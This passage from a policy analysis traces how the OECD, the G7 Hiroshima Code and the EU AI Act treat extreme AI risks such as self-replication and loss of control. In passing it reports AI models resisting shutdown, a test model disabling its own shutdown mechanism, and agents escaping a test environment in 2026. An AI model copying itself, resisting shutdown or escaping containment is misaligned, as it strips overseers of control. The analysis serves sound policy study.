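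The list includes "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks", such as AI making it easier for people outside governments to design or obtain a weapon. It also includes the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", offensive hacking, and the ability to control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. Nothing in the OECD Principles is this specific. Some of the list's wording later appeared in EU law.

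The quoted item on weapons mostly concerns misuse, while the one on self-replication concerns a model that might copy itself against its operator's wishes. The self-replication item is the closest the G7 came to naming loss of control, a phrase that does not appear in the code. The G7 did not explain what counts as self-replication or what a developer should do if a test detects it.

*G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an article in the Australian magazine Information Age, called these items a "tacit endorsement" of the position that AI may threaten humanity's existence as nuclear war or climate change might. This goes too far, because a government can worry about a chemical attack, or about software that spreads like a computer virus, without expecting human extinction. The largest harm that the G7 described was a chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or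 an entire community", which could be a catastrophe but falls far short of human extinction.

In the code's strongest sentence, which has attracted less attention, the G7 called it "not acceptable" for developers to build or release advanced systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, it prohibits such development as well as use. But the G7 left "substantial" undefined, so a developer can always judge its own risk to be smaller than that.

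### How the reporting framework came about

Because the code is voluntary, it would have little effect if nobody could see who followed it. In the code, the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and others. The G7's digital ministers endorsed the whole Hiroshima package on December 1, 2023 (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organizations applied the code.

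The OECD helped draft a questionnaire under the direction of G7 governments, with suggestions from businesses, universities and civil society groups. Business at OECD (2025) described the OECD as "informed by leading AI developers" in this work. Companies therefore helped shape the questions they would later answer, which probably made the questionnaire more practical but gave them some influence over what it would reveal.

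From July 9 to September 6, 2024, the OECD tested the draft with 20 organizations from ten countries, five of them outside the G7. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), the participants included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI systems. The OECD presented the results to G7 members on September 18. It then had to compare the form with existing ones to avoid duplication, look for ways to shorten it, and design an online version.

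The final framework went online on February 7, 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. Organizations submit reports voluntarily, and the OECD publishes them. According to ITEdgeNews' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, the questions cover how a company assesses risks, reports incidents and shares information. Other sections cover governance, ways to identify AI-generated content, safety research and the use of AI for global benefit. Companies describe their practices and compare them with the code. A developer can explain how it looks for signs of self-replication, but the framework has no passing or failing answers.

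The first batch of reports, published in April 2025, came from 19 companies, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD analyzed 20 submissions that September and now counts 25 reports for the first round, probably because more arrived later.

### What developers reported about extreme risks

The reporting organizations included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) called its findings "preliminary insights". The OECD (2025) emphasized increasingly sophisticated methods in its announcement, such as adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some organizations also used AI tools to study how their models behaved.

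The main finding on systemic and society-wide risks was that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing them, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller ones focused on specific risks and gave information directly to clients in their contracts. In its own summary, the OECD wrote that approaches to identifying risk were "as diverse as the areas of concern".

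The difference has two plausible causes, which call for different responses. A company with thousands of employees can afford specialists in biological weapons, while a start-up may need help to do the same tests. Large developers also tend to build the most capable models, so they have more of these dangers to look for, whereas a company that uses AI to sort invoices may be right to leave nuclear weapons out of its report.

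Some developers also doubted that extreme risks deserved much space. Cohere, a company that sells AI to businesses, had signed the Seoul commitments and submitted a report. Its vice president of research, Sara Hooker, told an audience in Paris that Cohere had focused on privacy, security and the use of AI in many languages. She said others focused more on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks", MLex reported. Hooker questioned how useful voluntary commitments would be in the long run, but saw some value in standard questions.

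Such reports cannot show how well a company performs. Suppose two developers both report testing whether their models can copy themselves. One gives its model access to real servers and has specialists spend weeks trying to make it escape. The other spends an afternoon asking its model a few questions. Both statements are true, but they don't show which company is safer. A developer may also describe its tests in detail but omit an alarming result. And the companies that take the least care have the least reason to report, so the published reports probably make the industry look more careful than it is.

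Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found that the framework's flexibility had attracted a diverse group of participants but made their reports hard to compare. The flexibility also left unclear who was supposed to use the reports, and for what. They still thought the exercise was valuable to companies, both internally and externally. Journalists or investors can also use a published report to hold a company to its own description if an incident later contradicts it.

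The OECD has since launched a second version of the framework. It is shorter and better suited to small companies, and more than 50 companies had pledged to complete it by the launch, according to IT-Online. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page invites reports from companies that use or supply advanced AI as well as those that develop it. The OECD plans to use reports received by September 1, 2026, in its next analysis.

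Wider participation should reveal more about how ordinary businesses manage AI. It is less likely to improve understanding of extreme risks, because most new participants will have little to report about self-replicating models. Unless the OECD analyzes the leading developers separately, their answers on such dangers could become a smaller part of the results.

### The 2026 guidance on due diligence

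Due diligence is the work a company does to find, prevent and remedy harm connected with its business. The OECD has long published due diligence guidance for industries such as mining, and in 2026 it published guidance for AI. Two committees of governments, one for digital policy and one for investment, approved the text on January 26. The OECD released it at the AI summit in India, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and applies to investors and suppliers as well as companies that build or use AI.

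The guidance's two chapters contain neither "loss of control" nor "catastrophic". The OECD (2026) chose a "risk-agnostic approach" so that the guidance would not go out of date as opinions about AI risks changed. Each company must work out its own priorities.

The OECD included a list of possible high-risk uses, drawn from the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima Code. It begins with uses that pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, ahead of exam scoring and software that sorts job applications. The Hiroshima Code also includes self-replication, but the OECD's list omits it, probably because the list covers only what people do with AI.

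Much of the practical advice would nonetheless help against loss of control. Companies should be able to quickly "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results do not match its intended purpose. A developer unsure whether it can safely train a model at the planned scale could train a smaller or weaker one first. The developer should apply "state-of-the-art alignment and safety techniques", for which the OECD cites a survey of experts on the safety of artificial general intelligence. If severe harm is imminent or under way, the company should stop developing and deploying the system until it can manage the risks.

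The method for setting priorities could also cover a catastrophe. Companies are to judge a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects, whether it can be undone, and how likely it is. Human extinction would get the highest possible rating on the first three. The OECD's examples are much smaller, such as a biased welfare system that cancels payments to thousands of families, or a chatbot that advises someone to harm themselves. If one risk is severe but unlikely and another is mild but common, a company has to show that it is monitoring both and is ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time. A developer that thinks loss of control is very unlikely could follow this advice and still give that risk little attention.

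A passage in the guidance on suspending a faulty model and testing it before it goes back into service includes the sentence "In extreme cases, recovery may not be possible." In that context, this most likely means that a company may have to abandon the model permanently, not that humanity might be unable to regain control.

People concerned with other dangers were also dissatisfied. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, had campaigned for two years for stronger wording. In its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, it said it was disappointed that the final text "fails to identify the myriad human and environmental risks from AI", though it still considered the guidance useful.

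### Dilution or generality

The Principles are much milder than the experts' language. Governments may have deliberately weakened a warning they found alarming or politically awkward, or the wording may be mild because a short text for 47 adherents, from the United States to Egypt and Singapore, has to be general.

Ministers did not replace a stronger clause with the phrases "undue harm" and "undesired behaviour". The OECD had proposed both phrases in the same sentence that referred to loss of control. The report of April 2024 therefore supports dilution less than it first seems to, even though it gives loss of control as the reason for a clause that does not mention it. Ministers added "as appropriate", which weakened the duty, and "safely", which if anything strengthened it. If someone removed a more explicit warning, they did so before April 24, in drafts that are not public.

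Governments also did not treat the phrase "losing control" as taboo, since their delegates had worked on a report to ministers that contained it. But that report was internal, and a delegation might tolerate a phrase there that it would reject in a public standard.

The Hiroshima Code weakens one version of the dilution theory. All seven G7 countries belong to the OECD, and in October 2023 they had publicly accepted a warning about self-replicating models, so they are unlikely to have found the subject too embarrassing to mention six months later. Another member of the Council could have blocked it with a single objection. The two texts also have different purposes. The code covers what developers of the most advanced systems should test for, and the G7 can revise it as the technology changes. The Principles apply to every AI system, including a supermarket's stock-control program, for which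 a clause on self-replication would make little sense.

Generality does not fully explain the wording either. In 2024 ministers named disinformation, harmful bias and violations of intellectual property, and a few words on loss of control would not have made the text noticeably longer or narrower. Governments broadly agreed that disinformation was a problem, whereas loss of control divided even the OECD's own experts. When governments must adopt a text by consensus, it is easier to cover a disputed danger in general terms than to name it.

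The most likely explanation therefore combines the two. The drafters probably chose broad words deliberately, so that governments which disagreed about loss of control could all accept a duty to keep AI systems under control. This differs from dilution because the text kept the duty even though it dropped the warning. OECD Watch's complaint about the 2026 guidance supports this explanation, since the OECD again avoided listing all the dangers, even familiar ones.

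The drawback of this choice is that officials who read only the Principles learn that it should be possible to switch AI systems off, but not that an ordinary off switch may not be enough because some systems might resist. Governments will have a chance to reconsider the wording by May 2029, when the next report on the Recommendation is due.

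## Objections from business advisers and member governments

Doubt about extreme risks was one possible reason to prefer general wording in OECD texts. Another was that business groups have a different idea of how governments should regulate AI. They think rules should be proportionate to the risk and depend on how people use a system and what role each company plays. They also want rules to be compatible across countries and not to slow the adoption of useful technology, because they consider lost growth a harm too. For example, if a cautious rule keeps a hospital from using a good diagnostic program for two years, some of its patients get worse care in the meantime.

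Someone can hold this view and still consider loss of control possible. The disagreement is mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

The idea that AI rules should be risk-based is also widely accepted outside industry. CERRE (2023), a Brussels think tank, advised the G7 and other countries to adapt the "risk-based approach" of the European Union's AI Act to generative AI. Many companies consider that law too strict, so agreement on a risk-based approach does not by itself settle how strict the rules should be.

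### What Business at OECD accepts and opposes

Business at OECD (BIAC) speaks for national federations such as Japan's Keidanren and the Confederation of British Industry, which together represent more than 10 million companies. Very few of these companies can be developing the most advanced AI models. Most buy AI or build products on it, like the small technology firms that belong to ACT.

Business at OECD addressed a statement to the ministers who adopted the revised AI Principles in May 2024. Much of it concerns competitiveness. Business at OECD complained of "ever increasing regulatory burdens", and only 10 percent of respondents to its survey of national federations saw positive developments in better regulation. On AI, however, it supported "the establishment of more guardrails" and urged the OECD to start monitoring the G7's Hiroshima Code quickly, with a pilot. The code covers biological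 weapons and self-copying models, but Business at OECD did not mention those risks.

Business at OECD was more guarded a year later, once the monitoring system existed. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) calls the framework "a promising potential tool" and stresses that companies report voluntarily and "at the discretion of individual organizations". Business at OECD also hopes the reports will make companies' precautions easier to compare. The Brookings study of the reports showed that discretion and comparability conflict to some extent.

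Business at OECD gives the fullest account of the business position in *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026). It recommends a "tiered, risk-based and precise approach" that builds on existing laws, so that companies can match their precautions to "actual risks" and avoid unnecessary ones. It calls for clear expectations for testing, monitoring and responding to incidents, mainly to protect against attacks such as the theft of a model. It also acknowledges that companies need to understand AI risks better, from unreliable operation and bias to "broader societal or security implications". That last phrase could include a catastrophe, but the paper gives no example.

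| Document | What it accepts | What it opposes or resists | Mention of catastrophic AI risk or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to ministers, 2024 | More guardrails on AI; monitoring of the Hiroshima Code | Growing regulatory burdens in general, but no particular AI rule | None |
| Statement on the reporting framework, 2025 | Public reports in a common format | Nothing openly, though it stresses that reporting is voluntary | None |
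| Paper on advancing AI, 2026 | Risk-based rules, testing, monitoring and incident response | Fragmented national rules, data localization, forced disclosure of model weights or source code | None |

Open opposition is therefore limited to a few items, none of which is the OECD's work on extreme risks. The closest is the forced disclosure of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. Business at OECD discusses forced disclosure as a trade barrier, in the same sentence as laws that require companies to store data within a country.

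People who worry about catastrophic misuse might well agree with the business position on weights, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. They would probably disagree if the rule only required a company to let a government laboratory inspect the weights in confidence. The paper does not distinguish between public release and confidential inspection.

The silence on loss of control is harder to interpret. Business at OECD may consider the subject irrelevant to its members, who mostly want to know whether an AI tool will work and who pays if it fails. It may also prefer not to draw attention to a danger that could lead to stricter rules, or its federations may disagree among themselves. The three documents don't show which explanation is right, so the silence is poor evidence of opposition. The survey on risk thresholds is better evidence, because private-sector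 participants were openly less keen than others on using training compute to select systems for scrutiny. But they answered as individuals, not on behalf of Business at OECD.

The omission still matters in practice because the 2026 paper recommends giving AI more to do. It urges governments to adopt "AI-first" strategies and let AI agents handle tasks such as simplifying tax filing and streamlining benefit applications. It recommends training the officials who will oversee these systems, but does not discuss how they would stop an agent that went wrong. The paper praises the 2024 revision of the AI Principles for its commitments on transparency, reliable information and responsible business conduct, but does not mention the clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems. That clause would be very important to a ministry that used an agent to handle benefit applications.

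### When proportionate rules come too late

The best reply to the business view is that evidence of harm may come too late. A regulator can repair most of the damage from a biased hiring tool, so it may be reasonable to let companies use such tools first and correct the rules afterward. This approach fails if the first clear evidence of a risk is a disaster from which a society cannot recover.

In its 2026 paper, Business at OECD supports shared tools to find and address risks "proactively". It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, partly because they can reveal new risks early. The reply is therefore strongest against a stricter version of the business view, that only harm that has already happened justifies a rule. Whether "actual risks" means only such harm is open to interpretation. A laboratory test in which a model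 disables its own shutdown mechanism demonstrates a hazard without any harm, and a proportionate rule could take such tests into account.

The economic side of the dispute involves a trade-off between earlier productivity gains and a lower risk of catastrophe, which a rough calculation can illustrate. The OECD estimates that strong adoption of AI could raise labor productivity by up to one percentage point a year over the next decade. Suppose a precaution delays a country's gain by a year, at a cost of 1 percent of one year's output, and the country then catches up. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would cost the country ten years' output. The precaution is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If the country never catches up, it loses about 1 percent of output in each year of the decade, and the precaution has to lower the chance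 by more than 1 percentage point.

Apart from the productivity estimate, these numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides would need to agree on. An official who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 should reject the precaution in both cases. One who puts it at 1 in 20, and thinks the precaution would halve it, should accept it in both. Neither official is indifferent to growth or to safety. Because nobody can estimate the probability reliably, an appeal to proportion cannot settle the argument. (Human extinction does not fit the calculation at all, since it would also end the lives of everyone who might have been born later.)

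The cost of a precaution also depends on whom it covers. A duty to test the most advanced models before release would apply to a handful of developers, and a hospital could keep buying existing tools, so the duty would cost much less than losing a year of all the gains from AI. The business argument about forgone growth is much stronger against rules that burden every user of AI than against rules for leading developers.

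Rules based on how people use AI suit a general-purpose model that one company uses to write advertisements and another to recommend medical treatment, but they can miss dangers that arise before anyone uses the system. When OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in 2026, they had no customer and no approved use, so a rule that applied only to high-risk uses might not have covered them.

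The demand for compatible rules across countries is easier to reconcile with concern about extreme risks. The OECD's expert group wanted common safety standards so that countries would not compete by relaxing their rules, and Business at OECD wants common rules so that companies do not have to follow dozens of different ones. The same standard could achieve both aims, but the two groups might still disagree about how strict it should be, since a weak common standard can also save companies money. Business at OECD rejects "a race to the bottom regarding regulatory or compliance standards" in its discussion of data flows, but it does not discuss a race among AI developers.

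### What G7 governments said in 2023

The best public evidence of governments' worries is a questionnaire that the OECD sent to G7 members in 2023. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents the results as a snapshot of the first half of that year. According to the summary in the OECD's 2024 *Digital Economy Outlook*, G7 members saw false information, intellectual property infringement and privacy breaches as major near-term threats from generative AI. They were unanimous about the benefits, counting higher productivity and more innovation among the greatest opportunities.

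The digital ministers used the results on September 7, when they met online to plan a code of conduct. Their statement (G7, 2023) listed transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety among the key areas of concern. It did not rank these concerns or mention loss of control.

The questionnaire does not show that the governments considered loss of control unimportant. It was about generative AI, systems that produce content such as text and images, and the OECD singled out near-term threats. A government might rank a fake video of its prime minister as the top threat and still worry about what AI agents could do ten years later. The ministers also described their list as examples, and "security and safety" is broad enough that it could cover loss of control.

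The drafting of the Hiroshima Code supports this caution. The ministers' September statement contained ten possible principles for developers, including precautions before release, protection against insiders who might steal a model, and ways to identify AI-generated content. None mentioned biological weapons or models that copy themselves, but the code that G7 leaders welcomed less than two months later included both. These topics were therefore added after the governments had set out their priorities. The public texts do not show who proposed them, but every G7 government accepted them.

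In November 2023, 28 governments and the European Union also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. As the OECD noted in the *Outlook*, the declaration warned that the most significant capabilities of leading models could result in "catastrophic" harm. Many of the signatory governments were OECD members. Their willingness to sign a warning about catastrophe at a summit on that subject is much better evidence of their position than a missing item in a questionnaire.

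### The turn toward adoption

Before the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, an OECD blog post described "a clear shift" from the earlier summits toward the effects of AI on people. In another post, the OECD hoped that the summit would "help rebalance the global AI conversation" by putting everyday impact first, in places such as classrooms, clinics and farms. The OECD contrasted these places with "research labs and boardrooms", so the imbalance it had in mind may have been the dominance of AI companies as much as the attention to extreme risks.

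Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, gave a keynote at the summit on February 20. The OECD (2026) had announced that he would speak about how it helps people "in harnessing the opportunities of Artificial Intelligence". According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026), he began with productivity and investment, noting that AI companies now received 61 percent of the world's venture capital, up from 30 percent three years earlier. He said the OECD helped governments develop policies that were "pro-innovation, pro-adoption, and pro-safety".

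The main danger Cormann discussed was job loss. He estimated that about 27 percent of employment was in the occupations at highest risk of automation. The people who most needed training were the least likely to get it, since 23 percent of adults with low literacy skills took part in relevant AI training, compared with 61 percent of those with higher skills. He did not mention loss of control or catastrophic risk.

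Cormann did address safety in other ways. He said the number of AI incidents and hazards reported in the media had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. The increase may partly reflect wider use of AI and greater interest among journalists, and the figures do not show how severe the events were. Cormann also said that AI agents needed to become more secure, private and accurate "to support further adoption". The OECD made the same case for trustworthy AI in 2019, and it offers little reason to prevent a rare disaster.

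Cormann's remarks to a panel on AI safety at the same summit, about slowing down to test systems, suggest that he did not dismiss extreme risks. He evidently chose his subject to suit the audience. Even so, the keynote is the better guide to what the OECD wanted a general audience of governments and companies to remember.

Ministers from the Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi on the same day. In their summary, the co-chairs, from Singapore and South Korea, described the partnership's mission as AI that "promotes growth and well-being for all people" and is "safe, secure and trustworthy" (GPAI (2026)). A co-chairs' summary has less authority than a declaration because the chairs can write it without every government agreeing to each sentence. Business at OECD told the same meeting that it wanted "proportionate and enabling" regulation, along with investment in infrastructure, computing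 power and skills. The wording of the two is compatible, but this does not show that one influenced the other, since governments had their own reasons to want growth.

The summit's declaration had broader support, with endorsements from representatives of more than 90 countries and international organizations, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The declaration sets out voluntary principles for AI development, access, trust and cooperation, and emphasizes sharing the benefits widely. It is not an OECD text, and governments that endorsed it accepted no new duty toward the OECD.

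The same priorities appeared around other meetings. During the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in 2025, Business at OECD and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) jointly discussed AI, productivity and job quality, according to TUAC (2025). A contribution to *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, describes OECD work on a tool to help small companies prepare for AI, on the safety of minors online, and on revising the Hiroshima reporting framework. The contribution also links faster technology adoption with stronger productivity.

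A government can support both AI adoption and preparation for extreme risks. But ministers have limited time, and a summit about using AI on farms and in clinics leaves less of it for discussing models that resist shutdown. If the emphasis on adoption weakened the OECD's work on extreme risks, it probably did so by taking up this time, without anyone having to object to the work.

### The American rejection of centralized control

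In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who headed the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Given the setting, the objection was most clearly aimed at the United Nations. Whether it extends to the OECD can only be inferred.

Taken literally, the objection to a world AI regulator does not apply to the OECD's AI work. The OECD cannot license a model, inspect a company or order a country to change its laws, and the United States can block any new standard in the Council. American delegates had also helped revise the OECD's definitions of AI incidents. A government could reject a world regulator and still find it useful to agree on what counts as an incident.

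The American position could nonetheless limit what the OECD does next. An administration that distrusts international AI governance has little reason to support a clause on the most advanced models, most of which American companies develop. Its delegates could block such a clause without opposing it publicly, by declining to agree to it in a closed meeting. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

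During 2026 the US government became more active in overseeing its own AI companies. It may still have had the same objection, since a government can supervise companies closely at home while refusing to share that power.

The best reply to the American position is that countries can coordinate without central control. For example, governments could agree on a common test for self-copying models, and each could apply it to its own companies' models. But this would work only if governments trusted each other's testing, and an agreement within the OECD would leave out China.

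### The objection from unions and civil society

Trade unions and civil society groups often want stricter rules than business does, and part of their criticism of the OECD is that it pays too little attention to existing harms. TUAC made this point about the 2024 *Digital Economy Outlook*, in which the OECD called the long-term implications of AI "largely uncertain". In *Urgent action needed to guard against risks and harms from artificial intelligence*, TUAC responded that governments clearly need to act swiftly on risks to human rights, social cohesion and democracy. Veronica Nilsson, TUAC's general secretary, said that principles and codes of conduct were "not sufficient" and that regulation was needed.

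Nilsson also wanted to ensure that "humans remain in control of the trajectory". She was most likely referring to democratic control over how companies and governments use AI, which a society can lose even if every machine obeys its owner, rather than to the risk of losing control of AI itself.

TUAC had supported the OECD's work on due diligence guidance from the outset, but was disappointed again when the OECD published the guidance in February 2026. TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* objects that the guidance does not refer to the many risks that AI poses to workers, and calls it "little more than a collection of broadly available information". It argues that with specific recommendations, unions could have compared a company's practices with the OECD's standards and worked with the company to close the gaps.

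People worried about extreme risks could have made nearly the same complaint, because the OECD's general wording left out both the surveillance of warehouse workers and the loss of control over AI agents.

A stronger objection is that talk of distant dangers draws attention away from present ones. The OECD's *Outlook* attributed a version of this objection to unnamed critics of the debate on artificial general intelligence, and AlgorithmWatch has made a similar argument outside the OECD. TUAC's two complaints are compatible with this objection but would be just as valid if nobody at the OECD had ever discussed extinction.

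The objection has some force. An expert group cannot discuss everything, and a philanthropy paid for advisers to work on extreme risks while unions had to argue for a sentence about workers. Companies may also prefer debating hypothetical machines to debating how they treat their staff. But extreme risks could have displaced other subjects only where they received substantial attention. Present concerns were not neglected at the highest level of the OECD. Much of the second half of Cormann's New Delhi keynote was about jobs and training, and none of the speech was about extreme risks.

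Another reply is that the same measures can reduce both kinds of harm. The *Outlook* reports which solutions the members of the Expert Group on AI Futures agreed were most important:

- liability rules for harm that AI causes
- a requirement that AI systems identify themselves as AI when they interact with people
- research on how to evaluate AI systems and prevent accidents and misuse
- red lines, such as bans on certain uses
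- controls on the training and deployment of high-risk models

Several of these policies would help an underpaid worker as well as someone who fears a catastrophe. Liability gives a company a reason to check its scheduling software for discrimination and its AI agents for disobedience, and better evaluation can reveal either fault. Ideas that are mainly useful against extreme dangers, such as moratoriums on advanced AI or international statements about artificial general intelligence, had less support in the group. This suggests that people with very different fears can agree on a fair amount of policy.

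The causes may overlap too. The Global Solutions Initiative (2024), a think tank network, put discrimination, disinformation and the "vast and perhaps irreversible harm" of autonomous weapons in one list of threats. It argued that a few large companies make all of them worse by putting profit and power first. If that is right, limiting those companies' power would help both unions and people worried about weapons.

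The overlap is only partial, however. Requiring a chatbot to identify itself does not stop an agent from copying itself to another server, and testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons does not protect a worker whose employer tracks them all day. A ministry that can afford only one team of inspectors still has to choose between sending it to warehouses and sending it to AI laboratories.

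## Effects on national law and policy

Governments decide how to handle extreme AI risks through their own laws and budgets, where OECD texts have no legal force. OECD work on these risks may still have influenced their decisions, but similar wording is not enough to show that it did. For example, officials in two countries who both warn about self-copying AI models may have read the same OECD paper or attended the same summit.

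### Four tests of influence

Four tests help to tell such explanations apart:

- Priority: the OECD used the idea before the national government did.
- Wording: the national text borrows the OECD's language.
- Credit: officials name the OECD as a source.
- Rivals: no other source explains the match better.

None of these tests is conclusive. The OECD publishes so much on AI that its work will often predate a similar national policy by coincidence. Officials may credit the OECD out of courtesy, and a missing credit proves little because lawmakers rarely name their sources. A match in wording can be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on how unusual the words are.

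A match between a law and an OECD text is much stronger evidence of copying if it would rarely occur independently, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20 percent chance that the law's drafters copied from the OECD text, and copying would produce a particular match 90 percent of the time. If the match is a common phrase like "human oversight", which drafters would use 80 percent of the time without copying, the chance of copying rises only to 22 percent. If it is a misprint that would appear independently in 1 percent of laws, the chance rises to about 96 percent.

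### The definition of an AI system

The OECD passes all four tests with its definition of an AI system, whose current wording dates from November 2023. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act a month later. The act's definition, as reproduced in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), shares a run of about 30 words with the OECD's. Both describe a machine-based system that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". One of the few differences is that the OECD says systems vary in their adaptiveness (learning after release), while the EU says they "may exhibit" it.

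The European Commission has also acknowledged the connection in its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which refer readers to the OECD's explanatory memorandum for the phases of a system's life. However, the EU takes part in the OECD's work, and 22 of the EU's 27 member states belong to the OECD. Many of the same governments were working on the OECD's definition and the EU's AI Act in the fall of 2023, so the match between the two reflects coordination as well as influence.

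California is in some ways a better test of the OECD's influence, because the state has no seat there. In 2024 it enacted AB 2885, a bill to give state law a single definition of AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes the definition as derived from the OECD's "with minor changes". One change replaced "machine-based" with "engineered or machine-based", apparently following the US standards agency NIST. The committee's analyst liked this because future AI might run on living cells.

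The analyst also listed twelve other California bills that defined AI. Eight of them referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase that the OECD had dropped five months earlier, and two used the OECD's new phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives". A 2020 federal law also contained the older phrase, so some legislators may have borrowed the OECD's words without knowing their source.

The OECD has claimed credit for this success. One of its blog posts lists the EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States among the jurisdictions adopting OECD definitions. In comments to a UN advisory body in March 2024, the OECD called its definition important to legislative work in several jurisdictions (OECD 2024). The texts from the EU and California support these claims.

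The definition probably spread so well because governments give up very little by using it. Everyone gains from using the same definition, and few people care which one it is. California's analyst worried that 63 AI bills and resolutions in one session could leave companies with dozens of conflicting definitions. A duty to guard against loss of control is different, because some companies have to pay for it and many officials doubt that it is needed.

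### Self-replicating models in the EU AI Act

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists dangers that go well beyond the OECD AI Principles. Recitals are part of an EU law's preamble and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties. The act's articles require developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and the recital describes what it might be.

Three earlier texts contain most of the list. In July 2023, the White House published a set of promises by American AI companies in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The G7 issued the Hiroshima Code in October with support from the OECD, and the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) followed in November.

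| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima Code, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | Models that copy themselves or "self-replicate" | Adds "or training other models" | Nothing | As in the Hiroshima Code |
| Weapons | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | General concern about biotechnology | "development, design acquisition, or use" |
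| Physical systems | AI that can control them | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | Nothing | As in the Hiroshima Code |
| Chain reactions | Nothing | Effects on up to "an entire city" | Nothing | As in the Hiroshima Code |
| Control | Nothing beyond self-copying | Nothing beyond self-copying | "unintended issues of control" | As in the Bletchley Declaration |

The row on weapons is the strongest evidence of copying. The American companies promised to watch for AI help with the "design, acquisition, or use" of weapons. The G7's Hiroshima Code left out the first comma, which produced the meaningless phrase "design acquisition", and the EU repeated the mistake. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, so the EU almost certainly copied the G7's text or one based on it.

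The European Commission's *Recital 110* page attributes its list of risks to "international approaches" without naming any. The phrase fits the G7 and Bletchley texts and does not refer specifically to the OECD.

The OECD can therefore claim only indirect influence, through its support for the Hiroshima Process, which spread the warning about self-replication. There is no sign that the OECD supplied the wording. The warning appeared in the American commitments three months before the Hiroshima code of conduct, and the White House announced at the time that it would work with allies on an international code. The OECD's own clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems came too late to influence the AI Act, since the European Parliament voted for the Act in March 2024 and ministers added the clause to the Principles in May.

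### Loss of control in the EU code of practice

The recital's words on control led to a stronger provision. The governments at Bletchley had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and recital 110 repeats the phrase exactly. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, changed this to control "over autonomous general-purpose AI models". By July 2025 the Commission was writing about "loss of control over the model" in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The idea became more explicit at each step, and each step can be explained without the OECD's influence.

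That month the Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a security research center in Washington, notes, but it gives companies a way to comply with the act's binding rules. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign must take a series of steps before major decisions, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. The first is to list possible systemic risks. Loss of control is one of four risks that need particular attention, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

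If a company that has signed the code builds a model to manage other companies' computer networks, it has to consider whether people could lose control of the model, even if its engineers think this is far-fetched. The OECD AI Principles do not require this.

The OECD took up uncontrollable AI fairly early. Its staff and experts were discussing it in October 2022, a year before the Bletchley summit, but they did so in a closed workshop, and the idea was already familiar to AI researchers.

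Shared wording is weak evidence of the OECD's influence. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, which sounds like the OECD's language. But an EU expert group published guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its Principles. The phrase is now so common that it reveals almost nothing about where a text came from.

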